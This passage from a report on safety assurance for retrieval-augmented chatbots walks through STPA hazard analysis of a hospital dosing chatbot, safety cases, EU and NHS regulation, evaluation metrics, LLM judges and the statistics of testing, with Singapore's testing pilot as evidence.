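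Asylum applicants have less information to help them spot a mistake. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office doesn't tell them when it uses AI in their cases. A lawyer who receives a refusal can compare its reasoning with the published country notes, which offers some protection against errors by the search tool. But the lawyer doesn't see the caseworker's question or the tool's answer, and may not realise that an omission began there. If nobody catches the mistake, the Home Office could send the applicant back to persecution, and later compensation would not undo that harm.

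The number of cases adds to the risk. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 asylum cases were awaiting an initial decision. If the search tool gave a materially wrong answer in 5% of them, about 3,100 cases would be affected. Caseworkers make mistakes too, and the tool might prevent some of those. But different caseworkers are likely to overlook different things, whereas a shared tool could omit the same exception in every similar case from one country. Reviewers who compared those decisions could miss the error because the decisions would be consistent.

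The legal opinion proposes showing applicants the output of both tools before a decision, so that they or their advisers can correct it. This would take time, and applicants without a lawyer might struggle to use the output. But disclosing the search tool's answers should raise few difficulties, because they summarise notes that the Home Office already publishes. Applicants and their advisers would also have a strong reason to check those answers for omissions.

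## Hazard analysis and the safety case for the whole system

Before a hospital lets its staff use a chatbot, it needs to work out which wrong answers could hurt patients and how those answers could get past everyone who might catch them. Safety engineers call this hazard analysis. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe in their handbook, analysts work backwards in four steps from the harm they want to prevent to the events that could cause it.

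### Losses and hazards

The analysts start by asking everyone with a stake in the system what they cannot accept losing. The hospital might list three losses:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or suffers an injury.
- **L-2:** Someone learns confidential facts about a patient without the right to know them.
- **L-3:** Staff lose time that they need for patients.

They then list the hazards, or system states, that could lead to these losses:

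- **H-1:** The chatbot displays a dose without a condition that changes it for the patient in question (L-1).
- **H-2:** The chatbot displays a patient's data to someone who may not see it (L-2).
- **H-3:** The chatbot gives no usable answer although the guidelines contain one (L-1, L-3).

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to name a faulty part when they state a hazard. If the hospital wrote "the retriever misses a passage", it might never look for other causes of a wrong dose. They also warn against the word "unsafe", since "the chatbot gives an unsafe dose" doesn't specify what to prevent. A hazard must also be something the hospital can influence. The hospital controls what the chatbot searches and whether a pharmacist reviews each order, but not how ill a patient is.

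The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by stating what the system must do to prevent it. For H-1, the chatbot must not display a dose without every condition in the current guidelines that changes it. The analysts can add a second constraint that if the chatbot leaves out a condition, someone must notice before the patient takes the drug.

### The control structure

The next step is to diagram who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a committee or a program. It acts on something below it, receives feedback, and decides what to do based on its process model, which is the information it holds about the current situation.

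Accidents can start when a controller's process model doesn't match reality. In one example from the handbook, an aircraft's wheel speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The automatic brake controller could then register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

In the hospital, a medicines committee approves the guidelines and decides which ones the chatbot may search. The IT team sets how many passages the chatbot retrieves and writes the generator's instruction. The chatbot selects the passages and states a dose, and the doctor decides what to prescribe.

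Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the structure can expose flaws, such as a controller without the feedback it needs. The hospital's diagram shows two such flaws. The generator receives only the top three passages, so it has no information about a fourth passage that changes the dose. The committee decides how to word the guidelines, but nobody tells it when the retriever misses a guideline.

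Where the chatbot belongs in the diagram depends on hospital policy. Rismani and colleagues faced the same question with their sepsis warning system. If doctors may ignore an alarm, it is feedback to them, but if the hospital obliges them to act on it, the system controls the doctors. A chatbot would gain similar control if doctors had to justify every time they departed from its answer, and they would then find it harder to override an omission in that answer.

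### Unsafe control actions

The analysts now ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, shown here for the chatbot's action of stating a dose.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example with saxagliptin | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | The chatbot states no dose although the guideline gives one and the doctor is waiting to prescribe | H-3 |
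| The controller takes it | The chatbot states 5 mg when the patient's eGFR is below 45 | H-1 |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot states a dose before it has the patient's eGFR | H-1 |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The answer ends after the usual dose and before the exception | H-1 |

They call the four categories provably complete, but the list of examples may still be incomplete, because someone has to know that kidney function matters for this drug.

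Each entry has to describe the real situation in which the action is unsafe, such as "when the patient's eGFR is below 45". "When the chatbot treats the kidneys as healthy" explains why the chatbot might take the action, which belongs in the last step. The hospital also lists unsafe actions by people. For example, the committee might add a new guideline without removing the old one, or the doctor might prescribe 5 mg to a patient whose eGFR is below 45.

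An unsafe action stays on the list even if a pharmacist would probably catch it, because STPA is a worst-case method and the pharmacist might be off duty.

### A wrong dose with no faulty part

In the last step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about. Suppose the guideline gives the usual dose of saxagliptin as 5 mg in one paragraph. The next paragraph says to halve the dose if the eGFR is below 45, but doesn't repeat the drug's name. A doctor asks for the dose for a patient with kidney disease, and the following happens:

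1. The indexing program has cut the guideline at its paragraph breaks, as its developers intended.
2. The retriever returns the three passages closest to the question. All three name saxagliptin. The exception ranks fourth.
3. The generator follows its instruction to answer only from the passages, and states 5 mg.
4. The support check compares the answer with the passages and lets it through.
5. The doctor opens the link, which shows the cited passage, sees the same dose and prescribes it.

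The patient gets twice the right dose, although every component has done what its specification required.

The generator did what the hospital had told it to do, which was only to answer from the passages, even though the question mentioned kidney disease and none of the passages did. If the hospital had also told it to withhold a dose unless the passages covered every condition in the question, the same answer would count as a failure. Hazard analysis is a way to find requirements like this one.

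This scenario suggests several requirements. The indexing program could attach each exception to the dose it changes. For questions about doses, the system could run a second search for the drug's name with "eGFR" and withhold the dose if it found nothing. Pharmacists could compare a weekly sample of answers with the full guidelines and report omissions to the committee, which would then have the feedback it lacked. Each new control needs its own analysis. For example, if a drug's guideline doesn't mention kidney function, the second search would find nothing, and the system would withhold a correct dose and cause H-3.

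Harm can also follow when the generator writes both doses correctly, for example if the doctor's phone displays only the first line. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask at this step how an attacker could cause the same event. Here the attacker wouldn't need to plant a false dose, because an accurate document about saxagliptin could be enough to push the exception below the cut-off.

The analysis doesn't estimate how often any of this would happen. It would produce much the same scenarios for a retriever that rarely misses an exception as for one that often does, so the hospital still has to test the system.

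### Starting from component faults instead

An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts with the system's components instead. Analysts list them, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects, often estimating how likely each failure is. For the hospital's chatbot, they might write that the search server could stop, an index file could become corrupted, or the generator could invent a dose. All of these failures deserve attention, and FMEA is a direct way to find them.

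The missed exception would probably not appear on that list, because no component breaks. An experienced analyst could still add "omits an exception" as a way for the generator to fail. But the generator can't include text it never received. If a hospital responded by buying a better generator, the chatbot might abstain more often, but it still wouldn't provide the missing dose.

A flight simulator at the University of Graz shows how a list of faults can point to the wrong repair. Its brake pedals kept breaking, although the same parts lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft comes to a stop, and without this feedback they braked harder and longer than necessary. Leveson and Thomas, who retell the case, conclude that the best repair was to the software. Someone looking only at the pedals might instead have ordered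 stronger ones or blamed the pilots.

They also use an aircraft battery to show how estimates of component failure can go wrong. Its manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's smoke-clearing system. An analyst who treated the battery and the smoke system as independent would have overestimated the protection.

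### Whether STPA finds more

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases where the analysts didn't know about a past accident, only STPA identified its cause. These claims come from the method's developers, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for some of the comparisons. The extra causes may also be trivial, or the STPA team may have found them because it was more skilled.

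Rismani and colleagues showed that the four steps of STPA can work for AI, but they didn't compare it with another method. The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked them against published research and with experts. The team had to widen the definition of loss beyond injury to include harm to patients' privacy and a doctor's reputation. They also found three main sources of unsafe actions in AI systems: malfunctions, poor decisions by designers or users, and bad communication between teams.

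One poor design decision they identified for the sepsis system would be to train the model on clinical data that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. This would be easy to miss in a test of the model, because the model could still score well. But the model would be no use as an early warning, because its alarms would depend on the suspicion they were supposed to precede.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA as slow, labour-intensive and dependent on experts whom most software teams don't have. It proposes that a language model do much of the drafting. Its example is an app that recommends walking trails using information fetched from a website, so it closely resembles a RAG chatbot.

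Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help identify 145 losses for 20 groups of people and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Covering all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One of the hazards was that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, which they say they wouldn't have thought of without a systematic analysis.

Some of the other entries were weaker. One "hazard" was that the system lacked a central dashboard, which under the handbook's rules is a missing control, not a hazard. Fifty hazards is also far more than the maximum of seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. Still, the later steps were useful because they revealed that the design included nothing to make sure anyone looked at the dashboard. This is a position paper with one worked example, so it shows that a language model can make STPA quicker, but it does not show that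 the result is as good as an expert's.

### A ready-made hazard model for RAG

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), a presentation from MITRE's work for the US Department of Defense, provides six critical scenarios that a team can adapt to its own RAG system. Charnetzki and Pomales used STPA to prepare the scenarios because, they say, even experts find it hard to start from scratch. In their model, a person asks a question, the system answers, and the person acts on the answer. Harm can start with the question or the answer, and people can still prevent it by noticing and correcting the problem.

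They divide testing into four levels:

- **Model:** the language model or embedding model by itself, usually judged from published benchmarks and documentation
- **Component:** the retrieval part or the generation part
- **Capability:** the complete RAG system, from question to answer
- **System:** the RAG system together with its guardrails and the people who use it

One example of how a team would set priorities uses an invented company whose analysts study competitors with RAG, as a stand-in for intelligence work. In it, AI specialists rate the technical risk of each scenario, and users rate how badly it would affect their work.

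| Critical scenario | Technical risk | Severity | Where to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor output goes undetected | High | High | All four levels |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Model, capability, system |
| Users rely on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | System |
| Users can't correct poor output | Low | High | System |
| Someone puts the system to an unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Capability, system |
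| A harmless question produces unacceptable content | Low | Low | Model, capability |

Undetected poor output is the only scenario that scores high on both scales. To rate it, Charnetzki and Pomales suggest asking whether the documents contradict one another, whether the answers require inference, and how users will judge quality. Those questions fit the hospital well, but it might rate other scenarios differently from the invented company. For example, malicious use might deserve a higher severity rating for a ward chatbot that holds patient records and that many people can reach.

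Only one of the six scenarios has tests of the retriever and generator, while five have system-level tests. If the hospital measured only its retriever and generator, it would not learn whether a nurse who spots a wrong dose can report it, or whether doctors have stopped checking.

The ready-made list saves time but is less detailed. The missed kidney exception falls under "poor output goes undetected", along with every other wrong answer that nobody notices. The hospital still needs its own control structure and loss scenarios to find out that the paragraph breaks are part of the problem. The presentation also proposes a method without data on whether teams that used it found more faults or had fewer incidents.

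### From hazards to a safety case

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the hospital, the top claim might be that the chatbot is acceptably safe for helping doctors on adult wards find doses in the hospital's guidelines, provided a pharmacist reviews each order before the patient gets the drug. Five further claims could support this top claim.

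| Claim | Evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has identified the important hazards | An STPA that doctors, pharmacists and IT staff have reviewed | An incident that nobody foresaw |
| The chatbot gives a dose with every condition that changes it, or gives none | End-to-end tests, including exceptions in separate passages | Reworded guidelines or a new model |
| Patient data reach only people entitled to see them | A search limited to permitted documents, and tests from different staff accounts | Outdated permissions |
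| Staff catch most of the remaining wrong doses | A trial with known errors placed in some answers | Fewer pharmacists at night |
| The hospital notices if the chatbot gets worse and can switch it off | Weekly checks and a named person with the authority to act | Checks that nobody reads |

The argument has to connect the evidence to the claim, and doing so often shows how little a good result proves. Suppose pharmacists test the chatbot on 300 dosing questions, chosen at random from those that doctors ask, and find no missing condition. The highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies:

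$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 1\%$$

If doctors ask 200 such questions a day, a rate of 1% means two incomplete answers a day. The safety case therefore also needs the claim that staff catch most wrong doses. But the two claims aren't independent, because a pharmacist who checks the order by asking the same chatbot the same question could get the same 5 mg. The hospital would have to require pharmacists to use another source.

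The safety case also applies only to the stated use. If doctors on the children's ward started using the chatbot, the test results from adult wards would not show that its doses were right for children. The hospital would have to block that use or extend the safety case to cover it.

### Model, system and deployer in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible for which part of such an argument. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A general-purpose language model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A RAG chatbot is therefore a system, even if its operator bought the model from another company.

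The company that develops a general-purpose model has to document it and tell those who build on it about its abilities and limits. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks throughout the system's life and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, such as a hospital, has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

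Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose, so a chatbot that advises on drug doses could carry many more legal duties than a canteen chatbot built on the same model. Under the Act as adopted, a chatbot is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess. As of October 2026, the duties for such devices did not yet apply.

This division fits the kidney example fairly well, because the model's developer can't know how a particular hospital words its exceptions and the hospital can't inspect the model's training. But the division works only if the developer and the hospital tell each other what they need to know.

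### England's clinical safety standards

England has two safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). Together they require a named clinical safety officer, a hazard log, a clinical safety case, and a recorded decision about how much remaining risk the organisation accepts. NHS England's *DCB0129* (2018) covers any organisation responsible for developing and maintaining a health IT system, so a hospital that built its own chatbot would probably have to meet both standards.

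Where DCB0129 applies, NHS England requires suppliers to follow it even if they already follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. This is because DCB0129 includes obligations that ISO 14971 doesn't fully cover.

The legal force of the standards is less clear than the official guidance suggests. Although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required", the national review explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. That means taking the standards seriously, which is a weaker duty than complying with them. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, with a duty to comply that came into force in July 2025 and was extended to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of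 the standards to use these powers.

The current versions were not written for RAG chatbots, and NHS England acknowledges that they don't adequately address the risks of AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 found important gaps, including in AI governance, interactions in complex systems and cooperation between organisations. The kidney example involves all three. The supplier may have set the cut-off at three passages, while the hospital wrote the exception without the drug's name. Each could complete its own hazard log without noticing what the other had done, unless they compared logs.

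The public consultation for NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England plans to publish its findings before it revises the standards, so the 2018 versions still apply.

Better wording may not be enough. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, supports keeping both standards but says that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. Flashman is the chief digital officer of Patient Safety Learning, and this is one practitioner's judgement, not a survey finding. He wants safety officers to have more time and authority, and reports of digital incidents to feed into the national system for learning from patient safety events. Both changes would matter for a chatbot whose documents change every month, because a safety case that the hospital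 finished at purchase would soon no longer match the knowledge base.

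## Measuring the parts and the whole

To support its safety case, the hospital has to measure how often its chatbot gives a wrong or incomplete answer. An end-to-end test, which checks the answers a doctor would receive from the complete chatbot, comes closest to measuring this. But it doesn't show which part to repair, so the hospital also needs component tests of the retriever and the generator.

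### Common measures, applied to one answer

Let *R* be the set of passages that a good answer needs, and *D* the set that the retriever returns. Two measures describe the search:

$$\text{context precision} = \frac{|R \cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{context recall} = \frac{|R \cap D|}{|R|}$$

Context precision is the share of the retrieved passages that the answer needs. Context recall is the share of the needed passages that the retriever found.

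Measures of the answer count its claims, meaning statements short enough to be right or wrong as a whole:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the passages support}}{\text{claims in the answer}}$$

$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{\text{claims that address the question}}{\text{claims in the answer}}$$

Groundedness is usually called faithfulness in testing software. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives two measures of answer correctness. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are correct, and completeness is the share of the expected information that the answer contains.

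Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of saxagliptin in kidney disease. The answer needs two passages, one with the usual dose and one with the dose for an eGFR below 45. The retriever returns the first, along with one on taking the tablet with food and one on side effects. The chatbot replies, "The usual dose of saxagliptin is 5 mg once daily. Patients can take it with or without food."

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
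|---|---|---|
| Context precision | 1 of 3 retrieved passages | 33% |
| Context recall | 1 of 2 needed passages | 50% |
| Faithfulness | 2 of 2 claims | 100% |
| Answer relevance | 1 of 2 claims | 50% |
| Correctness: precision | 2 of 2 claims | 100% |
| Correctness: completeness | 1 of 2 expected claims | 50% |

The answer could lead the doctor to prescribe twice the right dose, yet it scores 100% on two measures. Only context recall and completeness reflect the missing exception, since the other low scores come from harmless extras. If the retriever returned just its top passage, context precision would rise to 100% even though the kidney dose would still be missing. The mean reciprocal rank, another search measure that Gan and colleagues describe, would also be perfect for this search, because it depends only on the position of the first relevant passage.

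Small differences in a formula can also change the score. IMDA calculates completeness by dividing the number of accurate claims in the answer by the number of claims in the expected answer. A tester who counted every true statement as accurate would score this answer two out of two, because the remark about food would make up for the missing dose. The tester should count only claims that match the expected answer.

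### How software calculates the scores

Testing software usually scores a long answer by having a language model split it into claims. An LLM judge, which may be the same model, then compares each claim with the retrieved passages or the expected answer.

Splitting an answer into claims can separate a rule from its condition. In an example from IMDA, a shop's chatbot says that customers can get a refund for headphones but have to return them within 14 days. The first claim after the split is only that customers can get a refund. If a hospital's chatbot left out such a condition, the judge could still mark the remaining claim as correct.

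The software may also give every claim equal weight. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers a pilot in which outside firms tested 17 applications built on language models. It gives the example of a summary of a colonoscopy report, which may be useless if the number of polyps is wrong, however many other details are right.

The word "faithfulness" can mean different things in different tools. The foundation notes that some tools check whether the passages support each claim, and others check only whether the passages contradict it. If the chatbot added that saxagliptin needs no adjustment in liver disease, and the passages didn't mention the liver, the claim would fail the first test and pass the second.

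Context recall is the hardest measure to automate, because someone has to know which passages the retriever should have found. Without that list, testers can measure only context precision. A common shortcut is to have a language model write a question from a passage, and then treat that passage as the one to retrieve. IMDA warns that other passages may answer the question equally well, in which case the test penalises a retriever for finding them. A more dangerous error is to give full marks to a retriever that missed a passage the answer needs. For example, if a model writes a question from the paragraph on saxagliptin's usual dose, only that paragraph counts as correct, and a search that misses the kidney exception scores 100%.

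Older measures compare words instead of claims, so they are poor at checking doses. If the correct dose is 2.5 mg, the sentence "The dose of saxagliptin is 5 mg once daily" is wrong but shares eight of its nine words with the correct version. A correct answer in different words would score far lower.

### Predicting the whole from the parts

Suppose a retriever finds the needed passages for 80% of questions, and a generator answers 90% of questions correctly when it has them. The hospital's chatbot could still answer less than 72% of questions (80% × 90%) correctly, because testers often measure the generator with only useful passages, while a real retriever mixes in distracting ones.

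Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested how well their five models could use perfect and mixed passages to answer 1,000 harmless questions from an existing test set. The perfect passages contained the answer, while the mixed ones combined distracting text with a limited amount of text containing it.

| Model | No passages | Perfect passages | Mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 33.3% |
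| Gemma 3 12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 20.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 24.1% |

Some of the drop may have come from mixed sets that lacked the answer. If that were the only cause, Gemma's score would imply that about 29% of the sets contained the answer, and Llama's would imply 19%. Both models answered the same questions, so they probably also differed in how well they handled distracting text.

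The models' scores with perfect passages correlate with their scores with mixed passages at about 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Llama falls from third place with perfect passages to last with mixed ones. Five models are too few for a reliable correlation, but an operator choosing between Llama and Ministral on perfect passages alone would have picked Llama, which did worse on mixed passages.

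Skill with harmless questions did not predict safety any better. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected models that were good at using passages to also give more correct answers to harmful questions when a document contained the answer. Instead, the better models tended to give fewer (a correlation of −0.70). With five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in five.

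Tests of separate filters can mislead in the same way, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with their stack of safeguards.

### Designs that locate a fault

A tester can check whether the retriever is at fault by replacing its results with the correct passages. If the saxagliptin answer becomes correct once the tester adds the missing passage by hand, retrieval was the problem. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also supplied documents directly when testing harmful questions, because a poor retriever might miss a harmful document and make the model look safer than it is.

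Testers can also swap or switch off one part and repeat the whole test. Lewis and colleagues, for example, replaced their vector retriever with BM25. But changing one part at a time can miss effects that depend on two parts together, such as the gains from combining the passage filter and the new search query in Kim and colleagues' medical system. To catch such effects, a hospital with two retrievers, two generators and two filters would have to test all eight combinations.

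A third design introduces a known fault. KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency, generates questions from a knowledge base, then removes the relevant information one piece at a time to test whether the model still answers. The hospital could delete the kidney exception from a copy of its index and check whether the chatbot declines to answer. It could also add an outdated guideline, or mark a patient's record as restricted and ask about it from a porter's account.

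All of these designs work better if the system logs every intermediate step. For each answer, the log should include the rewritten question, the user's access rights, the ranked passages (including some below the cut-off), the full context, the generator's draft, and each filter's verdict. It should also record the version of every document and component, because otherwise nobody can reproduce an error after an update. These logs may contain patient data, so they need their own access controls.

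In the pilot, the testing firm Softserve examined intermediate steps in an application that summarises medical reports for Changi General Hospital and recommends follow-up based on guidelines. The usual test would compare the final text with an expert's version. Softserve also compared the facts the model had extracted with the expert's list, and used the guideline's fixed decision tree to work out which recommendation those facts implied. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault lies in a step after extraction. Softserve ran both of these checks with ordinary scripts rather than an LLM judge. The foundation considers the extra effort best suited to high-stakes uses.

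### Tracing one wrong answer

With a good log, an investigator can follow the missing fact through the system.

| Question | How to check | Possible repair if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was the fact in the knowledge base? | Search the documents by hand | Add or correct the document |
| Did the retriever find it? | Look for it in the ranked list, above and below the cut-off | Change how the documents are split, the query or the cut-off |
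| Did the generator use it? | Compare the draft with the context | Change the instruction, the passage order or the model |
| Did it get through the filters? | Compare the draft with the displayed answer | Adjust the filter |
| Did the reader understand it? | Ask the reader, or watch others use the same answer | Change the wording or the display |

For the saxagliptin answer, the guideline contained the fact, but the passage stating it ranked fourth and was left out of the context, so the investigator stops at the second question. The investigator should then add the passage to the context and ask the chatbot again. If it still answers 5 mg, the system has a second fault.

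Checking for further faults helps a hospital decide what to repair. Suppose it traces 50 wrong answers and finds that the first fault in 25 of them was in retrieval. When the investigator supplies the missing passages, seven of those 25 answers are still wrong. A perfect retriever would therefore correct only 18 of the 50 answers.

The first "no" isn't always the best place for a repair either. The hospital could raise the cut-off from three passages to four, but rewriting the guideline so that the exception names saxagliptin would help with every question about the drug and with any future retriever.

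### Language models as judges

Experts can't read every test answer, so most testers also use LLM judges. Either 13 or 14 of the 17 pilot applications used them (the text and table of the AI Verify Foundation report give different counts). IMDA warns that these judges may give different verdicts on the same answer, rate longer answers more highly, or share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. In the pilot report, Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC says a judge might also favour answers from a generator in the same model family, though PwC hasn't observed this in its own tests so far.

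Before relying on a judge, a tester should compare its verdicts with those of experts. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used Claude Opus 4.7 to decide whether answers matched a reference, and compared its verdicts on 100 answers with human ratings. The two agreed 95–96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90–0.92. Matching answers to a reference is easier than judging harm, on which their three safety judges often disagreed.

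Even 95% agreement can be too low when errors are rare. Let *W* be the true share of wrong answers, *h* the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and *f* the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports an error rate *O*:

$$O = W h + (1-W) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{O-f}{h-f}$$

If 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and the judge flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the measured error rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The judge would still agree with the experts on about 95% of answers, but its kappa would be only about 0.4.

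The second formula corrects the estimate only if the tester knows *h* and *f*. A random sample of 100 answers would contain about two wrong ones, too few to measure *h*. The hospital should have its pharmacists grade a larger set that deliberately includes many wrong answers, especially ones that omit an exception. Pharmacists can disagree too, so two of them should independently grade some of the same answers.

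Fixed rules are often better than a judge for checking objective facts. A short program can check whether an answer contains both "2.5 mg" and "45". It would miss unusual wording, but it would give the same verdict on the same answer every time.

### Repeated runs

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then graded the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many accurate answers but also a handful of clear inconsistencies. Several models also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These were general chatbots, so the results don't show how much the answers from a hospital's chatbot would vary.

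If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 20% of the time, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Five independent runs have a 67% chance of revealing it at least once, and ten have an 89% chance. IMDA recommends reporting the average, best and worst scores across runs. If the results vary a lot, it suggests lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random the wording is. This makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more correct. For example, if the exception never reaches the generator, a lower temperature may only make the chatbot say 5 mg every time.

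### What a clean test can rule out

The calculation for the safety case, in which 300 clean tests still allowed an error rate of 1%, is an example of the rule of three. If *n* tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 test questions for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. If a chatbot passes all 50 questions, its true failure rate could still be about 6%, and if it passes all 200, the rate could still be about 1.5%. Tests of that size can find common faults but can't show that serious ones are rare.

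Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the approximately 10,000 that both the guide and the pilot report give. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. A missing passage would affect every run of a question that depends on it, so running 30 questions ten times doesn't give 300 independent tests. If only 5% of doctors' questions involve poor kidney function, a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 such questions. Even if the chatbot made no errors on those 15, its error rate for these patients could still be as high as about 18%, so the hospital should test that group separately with many more questions.

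### Weighing errors by severity

A plain error rate counts a missing citation and a dangerous dose equally. A severity-weighted score multiplies the number of errors of each type, *n*ᵢ, by a weight *w*ᵢ and divides by the number of tests *N*:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,n_i$$

Suppose that in 1,000 answers, version A of the chatbot omits 30 citations, while version B omits four and gives one dangerous dose. B is better by plain count, with five errors against 30. But if a missing citation has a weight of 1 and a dangerous dose a weight of 100, A is better, averaging 0.030 per answer against B's 0.104.

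The ranking depends on a judgement about harm, and it would reverse if a dangerous dose counted for less than 26 missing citations. The hospital should therefore choose the weights before it sees the results. IMDA gives the same advice about pass marks, and asks testers to document any later change.

A system can still get a high weighted score despite a severe error if enough of its other answers are good. For harms that are severe or irreversible, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", a limit that good results elsewhere can't offset. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, which would allow 80 unsafe ones. But a single failure on a high-stakes topic, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

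### Singapore's pilot and what followed

The pilot is useful evidence of how operators test real systems because every application was in use or about to be. Thirteen of the 17 applications used retrieval-augmented generation. Fifteen operators had their systems tested for inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers. They rarely used ready-made test sets, except to check for harmful content, because such sets don't cover a company's own documents.

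Finding suitable test questions was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 applications. Four testers couldn't see enough of the steps inside the system, and three had trouble repeating their results. Many tests took 50–100 hours of work in total and used only a few hundred cases, which, by the rule of three, limits what they could show about rare errors. According to the AI Verify Foundation, organisations also underestimated how much time their own experts would have to spend.

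The organisers chose not to see the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. But it also meant that the pilot produced no error rates and couldn't show whether testing made the applications safer. Its recommendations come from the experience of participants, about half of whom sell testing services.

According to the OECD, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox succeeded the pilot on 7 July 2025 as a continuing programme that matches operators with testers. In one of its tests, Fourtitude and the testing firm Dynamo AI examined a customer-service RAG chatbot for risks including religious, racial and royal sensitivities. The AI Verify Foundation reports that they concluded an operator can't simply copy guardrails from one setting to another.

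IMDA published version 1.0 of its guide in January 2026, after consulting more than 60 companies. The guide recommends testing the whole application first and then its components. Component tests are worthwhile even when the answers look good, because a chatbot can retrieve irrelevant documents and still answer correctly if the model can answer without them. The same chatbot may fail on a question that depends on the hospital's own policy.

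Singapore is also trying to make testers more reliable. In May 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced that the foundation would run a scheme to accredit testing firms. The scheme would judge firms partly on how competently they apply guidelines such as IMDA's, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA presented the scheme on 14 October, together with a separate guide to testing AI agents. Testers who use that guide check what information an agent accessed and whether it kept to its permissions, as well as the outcome, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. These checks would suit chatbots that decide when and where to search.

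### After a change, and after release

Changing one component can alter how the others behave. A new embedding model returns different passages, for instance, and Ouyang and colleagues found that a new generator may need them in a different order. The operator should therefore repeat the end-to-end test after each change, even if the new component scored better in its own test. IMDA also recommends repeating the full tests after significant changes to the model, instructions or architecture.

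The hospital needs to retest after adding documents too, because one new guideline can push an older passage below the cut-off for questions on another subject. It can run the search for all its test questions before and after the update, then regenerate only the answers whose passages have changed. It also has to update the expected answers, or the test will mark the new dose as wrong.

Comparing totals isn't enough. If the chatbot gives 12 wrong answers to 300 test questions both before and after an update, the update may have fixed four answers and broken four others, one of them about a dangerous drug. Developers who keep adjusting the system until it passes may also fit it to the test, so the hospital should keep some questions hidden from them.

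After release, the hospital can monitor how often the chatbot abstains, how often filters block a question, and how often doctors reword a question or open a source. It can also ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions every night. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the answers may change the next day.

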